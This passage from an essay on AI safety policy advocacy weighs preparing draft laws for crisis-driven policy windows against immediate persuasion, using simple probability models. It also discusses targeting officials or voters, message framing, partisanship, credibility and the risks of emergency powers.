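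Now suppose that a law has to pass within three years, because after that the technology will be too entrenched to control. We then multiply the 0.8 by the chance that either event happens within three years, which is 1 − e^(−0.25 × 3), or about 0.53, and get about 0.42.

Most of that drop would occur even with no risk of catastrophe. The three-year figure would still be only 0.45, because a window that opens once every five years on average often won't open in the next three. Two people who disagree completely about the risk from AI should therefore give almost the same probability of a window opening soon.

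The value of preparation is this probability multiplied by how much preparation raises the chance of getting a good law once a window opens. The table compares an increase in that chance from 10 to 20 percent with one from 10 to 30 percent.

| Time available | Chance that a usable window comes first | Gain from modest preparation | Gain from thorough preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.42 | 4.2 points | 8.4 points |
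| 10 years | 0.73 | 7.3 points | 14.7 points |
| No limit | 0.80 | 8 points | 16 points |

Suppose the same money spent on immediate persuasion would raise the chance of a good law by 10 percentage points, whether or not a window opens. Persuasion then beats modest preparation in every row. It also beats thorough preparation if there are only three years, but loses to it if there are ten. To match persuasion, preparation has to add about 24 points to the chance of a good law if there are three years, and 12.5 points if there is no time limit.

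Preparing proposals and persuading officials also make each other more effective. If briefings taught officials to recognize more events as reasons to act, doubling w to 0.4, the three-year chance of a usable window would rise from 0.42 to 0.66. This would raise the overall chance of success by about 7 percentage points for advocates whose preparation gives them a 30 percent chance of success in a window, but by only 2.4 points for advocates with a 10 percent chance.

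The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Windows and catastrophes arrive independently and at steady rates.
- Only the first window counts.
- A good law works as soon as it passes.
- Persuasion takes effect immediately.

The rate of usable windows, w, is the least supported estimate. Nobody has measured it, and people may recognize a usable window only after a law has passed. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence would not give warning shots, so a warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI and might lead people to address a different danger. If only a quarter of the assumed windows are usable, w falls to 0.05. The chance that a usable window comes first is then 0.5, and the chance that it does so within three years is only 0.13.

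The assumption that the rates are steady is also doubtful, since several incidents came close together in 2026. Faster AI progress could raise both rates. If both doubled, the chance of a window coming first would still be 0.8, but the three-year figure would rise to 0.62.

### Officials or voters

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes two largely separate routes to action, changing what policymakers believe and making inaction politically damaging. It says both matter but concentrates on beliefs because work on changing them has barely started.

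Officials who believe the risk is real may still be too busy to act on it. Bliss interviewed 53 people for *Existential Advocacy*, a study of lawyers and other legal advocates who work on existential risk. One said that lawmakers often ask how they can think about it with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat." Public pressure can make the risk more urgent to lawmakers. Trippenbach and colleagues add that when voters pay little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely determine the outcome, which in the United States currently favors the AI industry.

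Whether officials or voters are the better target depends on how much anyone stands to lose from the measure. Support from a few officials was enough to pass the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, but a limit on a profitable industry will need support from voters.

Leicht proposes a compromise in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Advocates would support separate groups that each speak for a particular constituency, such as artists on copyright or workers on jobs, instead of one broad movement. The template is Encode, a youth group that has campaigned for legislation against child sexual abuse material. Narrow groups are harder for others to take over, and one group's mistakes do less damage to the rest. But artists who win a copyright law have no particular reason to ask for limits on superintelligence, so someone would still have to make that case.

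### Extinction or nearer harms

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* describes a hypothetical woman who warns the world about an approaching asteroid and also posts constantly about zoning reform. People start to doubt that the asteroid is real because she has time for zoning. The essay concludes that AI safety advocates make their warning less credible when they take up other causes.

The comparison fits unrelated causes well but is a poor fit for AI-assisted bioweapons, which involve the same laboratories, models and tests. Job losses fall in between, since they come from the same technology but have different remedies.

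*The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) uses ControlAI's experience as evidence for being open about extinction. Some people had advised the group to focus on current issues, but it won its supporters in Parliament with a campaign about extinction and superintelligence. Trippenbach's message test suggests the opposite. The two results concern different audiences, and a lawmaker in a half-hour meeting has time to hear a fuller argument than a voter reading one sentence.

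Organizations that fear losing access to policymakers can have someone else describe the danger. AI Safety Connect holds large events alongside the international AI summits and has invited Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999 percent. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that some policymakers were shaken. The host keeps its relationships while its guests hear the full argument, although such an extreme estimate may make some of them doubt the rest of it.

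### National law or an agreement between rivals

A national law can't stop a catastrophe that starts elsewhere. Suppose American companies account for 60 percent of the risk from AI. A law that halved the risk from those companies would reduce the total by 30 percent, while an international agreement that halved the risk everywhere would reduce it by 50 percent. The national law would still reduce expected risk more if it were more than 1.7 times as likely to pass. But even a perfect national law would leave 40 percent of the risk, and more if companies moved abroad. People who think the remaining risk is intolerable will need an international agreement, even if it is unlikely.

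*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029. In a May 2026 poll, 51 percent of American voters wanted the country to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently (Fox News, 2026). Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans favored acting alone.

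The choice becomes less stark over time because a government needs national laws to carry out an agreement. Legislators could pass reporting and testing rules now, and add stricter limits that take effect only when rival countries adopt them too. That would reduce the fear of falling behind, though each country would still have to trust the others' inspections.

### Locking in a poor rule

Advocates can also make things worse. Leicht points out that a movement built around pausing at GPT-4's level, or around a fixed amount of computing power, would now be promoting an unworkable policy. Supporters tend to treat a change of demands as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is rising or falling.

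*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* answers that AI policy is already flawed and partisan. That is a good reason not to treat inaction as safe, but a mistake in a new law could still be hard to correct, especially if the law creates jobs for people who will defend it. Legislators can reduce this problem by letting a regulator update technical thresholds and setting a date to review the whole law.

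### Becoming one party's cause

Advocates can become associated with a party without saying anything partisan. *Shift resources to advocacy now* argues that this happened under President Biden. Advocates took technical proposals to the officials in power, who began to carry some of them out, and that was enough to create lasting Republican opposition.

The polls are mixed. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that the parties still differed on regulation. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 but 12 points higher in 2026.

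In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey, but the question mostly measures loyalty to a candidate. An advocate who needs a law to survive a change of government should still find sponsors in both parties before the issue becomes associated with either one.

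### Losing credibility

Leicht worries that politicians will dismiss real public concern if they learn that wealthy donors helped organize it. Legislators care about 5,000 activists mainly if they represent a wider public mood, since 5,000 votes matter little to them. In 2025 senior administration officials were already watching who funded AI safety groups. Donors can limit the damage by being open about what they fund.

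Careless language is a more immediate danger. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which Sherman said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only when people see the two as clearly separate. Leicht doubts that AI safety groups would look separate if they had the same donors.

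### Response risk

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use "response risk" to mean the harm that a response to a danger can cause. Climate scientists already include it in their assessments. If worldwide surveillance reduced the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points but added 3 points to the risk of permanent tyranny, total existential risk would rise.

Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex," in which governments use an emergency to take powers and then keep them. The PATRIOT Act allowed indefinite detention of migrants without prosecution, and its provisions were broadly the basis for the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. American presidents gained the power to launch a nuclear attack alone because of the fear of sudden nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp also cite research on natural disasters, in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions,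 after adjusting for severity. This is weak evidence that the powers cause deaths, because governments may use more of them when a disaster is worse in ways the data don't capture.

They are especially critical of "freedom tags", the wearable devices with cameras and microphones in Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance. They would rather ban a dangerous technology than watch everyone who might misuse it. They cite as a precedent a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research.

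Their main remedy is to put such proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens, followed by wider public approval. This would be hard in the weeks after a disaster but easier beforehand, when an assembly could examine a draft emergency law and decide which powers should expire.

### What practitioners advise

Nine experts in global catastrophic risk policy gave interviews for a project on feeding people after a nuclear winter or a huge volcanic eruption, and seven people answered a survey. All the experts had some interest in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, so they do not represent policy experts in general.

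They thought this movement emphasizes research too much relative to advocacy. In their view, research improves the proposal but has little effect on whether a government adopts it. They advised presenting catastrophe policy through familiar concerns, such as climate change, national security or economic growth. They also warned that getting a government to keep a plan on file is fairly easy, but nobody may use it when the disaster comes.

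The experts' advice varied by country. In Washington, political appointees come and go, so advocates have to build relationships quickly and act on brief opportunities. In Britain, civil servants do more of the work, and fewer lobbyists compete for their time. The experts generally did not favor working through international bodies, partly because countries might put their own laws first after a catastrophe. However, none of them specialized in the United Nations or the European Union.

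The seven survey respondents estimated the chance that ten full-time advocates could achieve a breakthrough in their country. Six said at least 10 percent, and three said more than 50 percent. These are optimistic guesses by people who favor the work. The guesses also concern emergency food, which has few organized opponents, so the odds would be much worse for limits on AI.

Other practitioners broadly agree about advocacy. In a February 2026 survey, leaders in AI safety ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. The legal advocates in Bliss's study prefer to choose goals and strategies by formal methods, to avoid bias and make their work as effective as possible. Bliss finds that this creates tension when they try to mobilize a wider movement, because people often join a cause for reasons that would not justify choosing it under those methods.

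### Actions that suit several models

Some work is worth doing whichever model turns out to be right, or at least under several of them.

| Action | Models that recommend it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a complete legal text | Kingdon's streams, crisis preparation, direct persuasion | Goes out of date |
| Keep up relationships with officials in both parties | Kingdon's streams, advocacy coalitions, direct persuasion | Officials leave |
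| Find out who could block the measure and what they would accept | Veto players, interest groups | The answer may be "nothing" |
| Agree in advance on what would count as a warning | Crisis preparation, expert-led precaution | Experts may not agree |
| Test a safety practice inside companies first | Company commitments, incrementalism | Companies may choose an easy one |

Relationships are probably the hardest of these to replace. An advocate can update a draft in a few weeks but may need years to become someone officials call in an emergency. Lawfare makes a similar point about governments, which may have to respond under intense time pressure without the shared trust they need unless they build it beforehand.

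The nine experts wanted funders to support advocates for long periods, because short grants make it hard to build credibility or wait for a policy window. If a window opens once every five years on average, a one-year grant has about an 18 percent chance of including one, while a five-year grant has a 63 percent chance. Funders could still review the work every year, as long as they don't judge it only by whether a law has passed.
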